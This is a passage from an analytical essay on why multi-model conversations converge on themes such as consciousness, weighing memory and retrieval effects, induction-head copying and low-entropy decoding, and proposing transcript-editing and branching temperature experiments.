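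Summaries are more likely to preserve a conversation's main theme than its minor subjects. A summary of 80 messages about consciousness would almost certainly mention consciousness, and it might strengthen the theme by stating it more plainly than the conversation did. But if each new summary has an 80% chance of keeping a minor subject from the previous one, that subject has only a 33% chance of surviving five summaries.

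With retrieval, the program stores old messages in a database and adds to the input those that best match the current conversation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stored messages are about consciousness, and so is the latest message. The ten closest matches will probably all be about consciousness, although only a tenth of the history is. Retrieval can therefore reinforce whatever the models are discussing. But it can also recover a passage from the beginning of the conversation that truncation would have lost.

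These differences lead to conflicting predictions. Losing earlier text could let a conversation move away from a theme, or it could remove the opening text that had kept the conversation away from that theme.

### Removing long-term memory

Kong and colleagues tested part of this with GPT-4-mini. For three runs of 200 rounds at T = 0.9, they switched off the database that gives each agent older passages and changed nothing else.

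The agents used a larger vocabulary, but diversity fell both within and across runs. Losing older turns therefore did not lead these conversations to new topics.

One possible reason is that the permanent instructions and recent rounds stayed in the input. The input at round 200 has the same components as at round 10 unless the database adds retrieved passages, which gradually bring in more of the conversation's history and could move the text further from its first block. Low within-run diversity in the no-memory runs might therefore reflect how little history accumulated rather than convergence on a particular theme.

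The fall in cross-run diversity has a similar explanation. Each database contains invented projects and events from one conversation, which should help keep the runs different. Without these details, the runs share more of their input. *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) describes a related effect in committees of models that have to reach a decision. Identical inputs led to different outcomes even at T = 0, and reducing the committee's memory made the outcomes less variable.

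Comparing three GPT-4-mini runs with three others gives an imprecise result. Based on the standard error that Kong and colleagues estimated for this model, cross-run diversity would have to change by about 0.13 to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment also can't test the effect of losing the seed prompt, because the sentence about an infinite space without rules stayed in the permanent instructions.

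Another analysis by Kong and colleagues suggests why removing old text may do little to reduce repetition. They fed finished transcripts through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and examined its induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The four strongest heads put 21% of their attention on the usual continuation and 13% on matched positions where something else had followed. The usual continuation was also the model's top prediction in 61% of 759 cases.

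The analysis looked for these repeats within single rounds, so the copying it detected needs only recent text. That text would still be in the input after the program dropped everything older. Some of the 61% must come from ordinary phrases that any model would predict, so the difference in attention is better evidence of copying.

The Mistral and Llama 2 conversations and the picture-and-caption chains also fell into loops or reached shared endpoints, even though each model received only the latest message, picture or caption. A long transcript may still strengthen convergence.

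### Retrieving more varied memories

Retrieval might preserve more variety if the program chose less similar passages. Kong and colleagues replaced the default ranking by relevance with a set of packing rules, which decide which memories go into the limited space:

1. The program reserves 45% of the space for memories from the last four rounds, 30% for those 5 to 15 rounds old and 25% for anything older. It normally takes no more than one passage from any round, or two from a recent one.
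2. It removes near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 or more, and then rejects any passage whose similarity to one already chosen exceeds 0.80.
3. If it has chosen the same memory in two successive rounds, it excludes that memory for the next two.
4. It sorts the candidates into topic clusters and takes one from each. It fills the remaining space with passages that are relevant and recent, differ from those already chosen and have not appeared often before.

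They tried these rules with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4. The rules did not reliably increase either measure of semantic diversity.

The similarity limit may be too loose to affect themes. In the default conversations, the second message had an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 to the first, and this average fell to 0.54 by message 92. If the packing program measures similarity in much the same way, ordinary messages on the same theme fall below the 0.80 limit, so the filter would catch repeated wording but miss repeated themes.

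The rules also leave little space for the beginning of a conversation. At round 200, a quarter of the space covers 184 old rounds. If the program drew on them evenly, the first ten rounds would supply about 1.4% of the retrieved text.

A more basic limit is that every memory comes from the same conversation. If 95 of 100 stored passages concern consciousness, the program has only five on anything else, however well it packs the input. It could give those five a larger share of the input, but it could not introduce a subject the agents had never raised.

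Another condition changed the instructions instead of the selection. The prompt called the memory "a blacklist, not a seed" and told the agents to pick a direction that differed from it in at least three respects, such as topic, setting or style. Only some models became more varied, and only on some measures.

The experiment with random noise also didn't test a lasting change to memory, because the program never stored the unrelated passages. Storing them would show whether outside material redirects a conversation when the program keeps retrieving it.

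### Window size in fixed tasks

Some experiments vary the size of the window more directly, although their agents have a set task. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), agents had to develop a shared code over 200 rounds. Some agents had only a rolling window of recent rounds, while others also had a scratchpad for notes.

In the version with the largest code, agents without a scratchpad reached accuracies of 0.50, 0.34, 0.52 and 0.52 with windows of 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds. Agents with a scratchpad reached 0.94 with a window of ten rounds. These figures come from one random seed, so the dip to 0.34 may be chance, but the scratchpad's advantage is large.

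This result indirectly supports the idea that a summary preserves a theme, because a short note can carry a convention forward after the exchange that established it has left the context window. In an open conversation between two models, a note such as "we end every message with a blessing" might preserve a shared style better than a much longer transcript. However, the agents needed a stable code to succeed, and two models in open conversation have no such reason to keep a style.

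*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let models choose their own goals in a simulated alchemy task with 188 trials. When the researchers cut the context to the last 12, 24, 48 or 120 trials, most models became worse at reaching their goals, but their choice of goals hardly changed.

If the same were true of conversation, a shorter context window would make the models lose track of earlier turns without changing which subjects they tended to produce. But the available goals were much narrower than the subjects of an open conversation, and the models had no conversation partner.

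The effect of memory can also be too small for an experiment to detect. In *DPBench* (2026), five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash competed for shared resources. They blocked each other completely in 90% of runs without memory, 85% when they could remember three steps and 90% when they could remember five. Each memory condition had only 20 runs, so the true rate with three steps could be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

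### Agents that keep notes

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* describes agents that could write, search and delete their own notes. In each of ten cycles, an agent also received its full history and a private message from its previous cycle. It therefore did not need the notes to recover lost text, though they could highlight part of the history.

Claude Opus 4.1 ended with an average of 32 notes, OpenAI's o3 with 11 and Grok 4 with about 6. All three Opus runs turned to philosophical questions about the agent's own nature, and all three o3 runs produced projects, while the three Grok runs followed three different patterns. These results don't establish that more notes make behaviour more consistent, since o3 was consistent with far fewer notes than Opus. The differences could come from the models themselves, because the experiment did not vary the memory within any model.

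Every reported temperature was between 0 and 0.2, so low-entropy decoding could also have contributed to the runs' consistency. The agents could also message a human operator, so the runs were not closed loops. Claude Opus 4.1 messaged the operator about eight times per run, and in one run it changed its approach after the operator challenged an argument.

One Gemini run shows how a stored note can keep a theme going. The agent had combined its notes into a description of its own identity. It then predicted that its next cycle would begin with a message to the operator, but instead it began by rereading the description. Analysing the failed prediction led it to write more about its own nature.

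In the most informative test, a different model took over the transcript after cycle 10 and rated its own degree of conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). Each figure below is an average over three histories.

| Model giving the rating | With its own history | With Claude Sonnet 4's history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
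| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.3 | 8.3 |

An inherited transcript can change what a model writes about itself, and Grok's rating moved almost from one end of the scale to the other. The model still matters, since GPT-5's rating remained well below the others with the same history. The ratings came from a single question rather than further conversation, so they don't show whether the effect would last.

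### Separating the loss of the opening from the loss of the theme

The no-memory runs removed text from many parts of the conversation at once. None of the experiments above replaced old turns of a free-running dialogue with a summary. Ko and Geiping note that most work on models trapped by their conversation history uses simulated users or repeated generations instead of two interacting models.

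Editing a transcript would allow a more direct test. Take a conversation that starts with 20 turns on gardening, moves to consciousness and is still there at turn 100. The experimenter makes four copies, each with a different input for turn 101:

| Copy | Input |
|---|---|
| A | The full transcript |
| B | The transcript without turns 1–20 |
| C | The transcript without turns 21–80 |
| D | A summary of turns 1–80, followed by turns 81–100 |

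All four copies keep the latest 20 turns, so the models can continue naturally. The experimenter then runs each copy several times for another 100 turns, at the same temperature and without removing any more text.

If the opening still limits how much the conversation stays on consciousness, B should mention gardening less often than A and move off consciousness less often. If the accumulated discussion keeps the conversation on consciousness, C should move off it sooner than A. If D stays on consciousness as long as A, the summary has preserved enough to sustain the theme. Running the same comparison on conversations stuck in a verbatim loop would show whether a summary breaks the loop. The experimenter would have to summarize the latest turns too, since two remaining messages may be enough to restart it.

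Shortening the input could itself change the model's behaviour. It would help to separate this effect from the loss of the theme by running an extra copy with turns 21–80 replaced by unrelated text of the same length. If this copy keeps discussing consciousness for as long as A does, but C changes topic sooner, the shorter input is the more likely cause.

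## Telling a shared theme from the effect of low-entropy decoding

Editing a transcript can show which passages keep a conversation on a theme, but not whether the conversation would have reached that theme under more random sampling. Conversations may converge on a theme because the software keeps selecting the most likely tokens, which leads back to the same stock phrases and their subjects. Alternatively, the models' probabilities may favour certain subjects however the software samples from them.

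### What each explanation predicts

If low-entropy decoding produces the theme, both the repetition and the theme should fade as the temperature rises. If the model's probabilities produce it, the theme should survive in new words. Suppose that at T = 0.5, 80% of conversations end up discussing consciousness and 60% fall into a verbatim loop. At T = 1, the results might look like this:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1, if decoding produces the theme | T = 1, if the model's probabilities produce it |
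|---|---|---|---|
| In a verbatim loop | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Discussing consciousness | 80% | 30% | 80% |

Loops become rarer in both cases, so counting loops alone can't distinguish them. Both explanations may also apply to the same conversation, with the model's preferences determining the subject and decoding causing the loop at the end.

The comparison works only while the text stays coherent. Incoherent text has no theme, so including it would make the shared theme seem to fade. The comparison also needs whole onset curves, since temperature can change how soon a theme appears.

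### Is Claude's "bliss" an entropy minimum?

Entropy could also fall without any change in the temperature setting. *The Bliss Attractor*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that this happens in Claude's spiritual conversations. It argues that as two models settle into similar topics, tone and structure, fewer continuations remain likely, so token entropy falls from turn to turn, with silence as the natural endpoint. The author is a psychiatrist who claims no technical background, and LessWrong rejected the post, but the idea is testable.

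It also addresses Clara Collier's objection, in the interview with Bowman and Fish, that a self-reinforcing loop should produce more output, not silence. Falling entropy would explain the silence but not the spirituality, since a conversation that repeated a recipe would also have low entropy. The psychiatrist therefore also hypothesizes that training texts link spirituality unusually closely with harmony and unity.

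The weakest step is the claim that models tend towards predictable text because their training minimizes prediction error. A model trained on fair coin tosses minimizes its error by assigning heads and tails a probability of 50% each. Sampling from it at T = 1 produces a random sequence with no drift towards all heads. If entropy falls in a dialogue, the cause must be something more specific, such as the self-reinforcement of repeated sentences.

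The psychiatrist found no published measurement of token entropy across the turns, and none appears to exist for Claude's free-running dialogues. Such a measurement requires the model's token probabilities. *ERGO* (2025), which concerns other kinds of multi-turn conversation, gives a suitable formula. For a turn of n tokens with entropies H_i, the average and its change from the previous turn are

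H̄(t) = (1/n) Σ H_i

ΔH̄(t) = H̄(t) − H̄(t−1)

The method in *ERGO* uses rises in this average to decide when to reset the context, so entropy evidently doesn't always fall as a conversation continues. In the experiments with novels, longer preceding text lowered token entropy in one open-weight model but raised it in another.

Average entropy per token can also be misleading when messages get shorter. A 200-token message at 1 bit per token has 200 bits of entropy in total, while a single emoji chosen with 3 bits of entropy has only 3. The average triples even though the whole message is far more predictable, so an experimenter should report both the average and the total.

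Measures called "entropy" can measure different things. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports "convergence entropy" in a simulated technology forum, where a lower value means that two messages are closer in style. It rose from 0.272 for adjacent turns to 0.287 for turns three apart, and the agents' context was also three turns long. This is consistent with models imitating text that is still in their context, but convergence entropy doesn't measure how uncertain their next-token predictions were.

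Claude's conversations usually reach the subject of consciousness within the first few turns. If token entropy fell only later, once the models were exchanging blessings, the drop could explain their eventual silence but not why they discussed consciousness.

### New words on a narrowing range of topics

New words kept appearing throughout the 1,000-round conversations that Kong and colleagues ran, though less often as the conversations went on. About 4.7 of every 100 words were new to the conversation in the first 200 rounds, compared with 0.7 in the last 200. Meanwhile, the topics narrowed, with the leading topic's average share of a ten-round block rising from 71% in the first 100 rounds to 84% in the last 100. Kong and colleagues also repeatedly drew ten short passages from the same part of a run and calculated how many distinct meanings they were equivalent to. The average fell slightly,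 from 7.16 in the first third of the messages to 6.96 in the last third.

A conversation at its entropy minimum should have stopped producing new words, so these runs had not reached the endpoint that the proposal predicts. But the growth in vocabulary doesn't prove that entropy stayed high. A cumulative count of distinct words can't go down, and even random draws from a fixed list of word frequencies, whose entropy never changes, keep producing new words for a long time.

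Kong and colleagues compared this vocabulary growth with random draws based on each run's own word frequencies. In the last 200 rounds, the conversations introduced new words at twice the expected rate (0.70 per 100 words against 0.35). Much of this difference may come from the comparison itself. A word that appears once in a run has about a 37% chance of never being drawn in a sample of the same length, so the real text always ends with the larger vocabulary. Shuffling the run's own words would give a fairer baseline.

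A compression test gives some support to the entropy proposal. Kong and colleagues used gzip, which shortens files by replacing repeated strings, to measure how much extra space each block needed when added to the earlier text. Later blocks compressed better. Following their own run's history, rather than that of another run by the same model, also helped later blocks slightly more than early ones. The wording therefore became more predictable from the earlier text, even though new words kept appearing. But gzip only matches exact strings within about the last 32,000 bytes, so it detects recent repetition and not a return to an old subject.

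Ko and Geiping found a different combination in their 20-turn debates. The spread of word frequencies narrowed and messages shared more words, but the messages' meanings stayed varied. Evidently, either vocabulary or meaning can converge more than the other, so measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other.

### Do rare words die out?

Sampling that avoids unlikely tokens should gradually remove rare words from a conversation. To test this, Kong and colleagues took the most common tokens from the first 40 rounds of each run, which together made up 10% of the text, and the rarest, which made up another 10%. They recorded when each token last appeared. In the final ten rounds of a 200-round period, 92% of the common tokens still appeared, compared with 17% of the rare ones.

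They read this as the progressive loss of low-probability vocabulary, but they describe no baseline for chance. If a word appears once in the first four blocks and its rate of use never changes, its chance of appearing in the last block is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%, so it would usually be missing by chance. Repeating the analysis with the blocks in random order would show how much of the gap comes from word frequency alone.

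Even a real loss of vocabulary would fit both explanations. Words such as "compost" could disappear because the decoding settings consistently favor more probable words, or because the conversation has moved from gardening to consciousness.

### Copying from earlier text

Repetition may come from induction heads, which copy earlier tokens. Kong and colleagues examined these heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To find them, they gave the model random token sequences that each appeared twice, so that it could predict the second copy only by looking back at the first. They then compared the model's scores for possible next tokens wherever a token recurred in the conversation transcripts.

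For example, a transcript might contain "shared light" six times and "shared silence" twice. At the next "shared", the analysis compares the model's logit for "light", the usual continuation, with its logit for "silence". Across 759 such events, the usual continuation's logit was higher by 3.92 on average, which makes it about 50 times as likely as the other continuation at T = 1. The usual continuation was among the model's ten likeliest tokens in 84% of cases.

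The temperature formula gives the advantage at other settings. The values in the second row below hold if every token in a 20-token phrase has this average advantage over a single rival.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the usual continuation | 2,540 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 26 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Chance of copying the whole phrase | 99% | 68% | 47% | 7% |

Copying weakens as the temperature rises, but at T = 1.2 it would still reproduce the phrase almost half the time. A loop that persists after a moderate increase in temperature may therefore still come from copying, and only the wording can show whether a theme has persisted independently of the copying.

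Copying may also keep a conversation on one theme. If "the nature of awareness" appears thirty times in a transcript, a model that reproduces the phrase brings the subject back even when the rest of its message is new. The analysis tracks exact tokens, so it doesn't test this effect. An experimenter could test it by rewording the repeated phrases without changing the subject. If the conversation then moves off the theme sooner, copying was helping to sustain it.

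The evidence for this mechanism is limited. In rounds where the heads attended more to the usual continuation, the model also favoured it more strongly (a correlation of 0.62), but the reported p-value implies only about 20 rounds. A correlation also can't show that the heads caused the preference, though switching them off would test this directly. Most importantly, only one small model, Llama, was tested, and it was reading finished transcripts. The result therefore shows what Llama would have predicted at each point, not why larger models wrote what they did.

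### A branching test

An ordinary temperature sweep mixes two influences. A conversation at T = 1 differs from one at T = 0.5 in how the models choose the next word, but also in everything they have already written. By turn 25, either difference could be responsible for the subject. The evidence so far suggests a way to separate them, though it is a proposed design and not an established protocol:

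1. Generate 20 conversations at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 1 with the same open-weight model, using the same set of varied seed prompts at both temperatures.
2. Stop each conversation at turn 20 and save the transcript.
3. Continue every transcript at T = 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with ten separate continuations of 20 turns at each temperature.
4. Score verbatim overlap, theme and coherence separately.

This makes 1,200 continuations and 24,000 new messages. Turn 20 suits a model whose theme appears early and whose loops appear late, as they do in many of the finished chat models. For other models, a pilot should determine where to stop.

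Continuations of the same transcript aren't independent. If differences between transcripts account for half of the variance in the results, ten continuations of each of 20 transcripts provide about as much information as 36 independent conversations. Five continuations of each of 40 transcripts provide about as much as 67, so using more transcripts is better for the same total number of continuations.

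A program can measure verbatim overlap by calculating the share of eight-word sequences that have already appeared in the transcript. The same measurement between unrelated conversations shows how much overlap comes from stock phrases.

Identifying a shared theme requires a judge that doesn't know the temperature and uses categories chosen in advance. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) used one fixed judge model to sort 60-message dialogues into phases. It also gave models survey questions after a finished dialogue, such as whether the world is safe or dangerous. Such a survey could detect a shared attitude even when two conversations have no phrases in common. Removing repeated sentences before judging would keep a loop from counting as strong evidence of a theme just because it mentions the subject fifty times.

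### Reading the outcomes

The table gives invented results for the two outer temperatures. Each figure is the share of continuations on the theme at the end.

| What affects the theme | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.5, then 1 | 1, then 0.5 | 1, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Present sampling only | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Both | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Neither | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

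A temperature sweep would produce only the first and last columns, so the first three rows would look identical.

If only the current sampling settings matter, the theme depends on continued low-entropy decoding and fades when the temperature rises, regardless of what the transcript contains. If neither the current settings nor the transcript matters, and verbatim overlap still falls at T = 1, then the theme persists in different words, which would be the clearest support for thematic convergence.

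An effect of history is harder to interpret. For example, 16 of the 20 cooler conversations might have reached the theme by turn 20, compared with 8 of the 20 warmer ones, with hardly any changing afterwards. Temperature would then have affected whether conversations reached the theme by turn 20, while something in the transcript or the model kept them where they were. The experimenter should therefore record whether each transcript is on the theme at turn 20 and analyse the two groups separately. Transcripts not on the theme show how often conversations enter it at each temperature, and those on it show how often they leave. These are the two probabilities in the earlier two-theme model, and no published temperature experiment has estimated them for open conversation.

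### Guarding the result

Raters should exclude incoherent continuations before anyone scores their theme, and the experimenter should report how many they removed. If they exclude 30 of 100 continuations and 56 of the remaining 70 are on the theme, the share among coherent texts is 80%. The share of all 100 is 56% if none of the excluded texts are counted as on the theme, and 86% if all of them are. When the range is this wide, the temperature is probably too high for the comparison.

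Token entropy at each turn shows whether decoding was low-entropy. The program should calculate it both at the actual sampling settings, to show how much the choice of token could vary, and at T = 1 without any cut-off. The T = 1 value allows a fair comparison between temperatures because it changes only when the transcript changes the model's predictions. If a theme persists while entropy at the actual settings is high, low-entropy decoding is unlikely to be the cause.

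Top-p needs its own comparison, since it can leave only one token to choose from. Running the continuations at T = 1 with and without a top-p cut-off of 0.9 would show whether the cut-off alone narrows the conversations.

At temperature 0, ten continuations of one transcript are nearly identical, apart from rounding differences, so counting them as ten results would greatly overstate the evidence. The experimenter should instead produce many transcripts by varying the agents' names, the speaking order or the wording of the seed prompt, and use the same variations at the other temperatures.

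### When the API fixes the temperature

Recent Claude models only accept a temperature of 1, so an experimenter can't run the full test on them. But a theme that appears at that setting can't come from a lowered temperature, because sampling follows the model's own probabilities (unless the provider also cuts off unlikely tokens). Training may still have concentrated those probabilities on a few tokens, which a higher temperature would have helped to reveal.

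The experimenter can still vary randomness by selecting among whole replies. At each turn, the program could request five replies and pass on the one closest in meaning to the other four. In a second set of conversations, it would pass on the reply furthest from the others. The model would write all five at its normal setting, so both sets of conversations should stay coherent. In the paraphrase experiments, choosing the most probable of ten candidates strengthened the cycle, so a selection rule can affect repetition. If a theme is equally common under both rules, a lack of randomness is less likely to explain it. The method requires five times as many replies, and it doesn't reproduce the effect of temperature on individual tokens.

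The effect of conversation history can also still be tested. An open-weight model can write the first 20 turns once at each of two temperatures, with Claude taking over at turn 21. Since the other model's style could affect Claude as well as its subject, some conversations should begin with 20 turns that Claude wrote itself.
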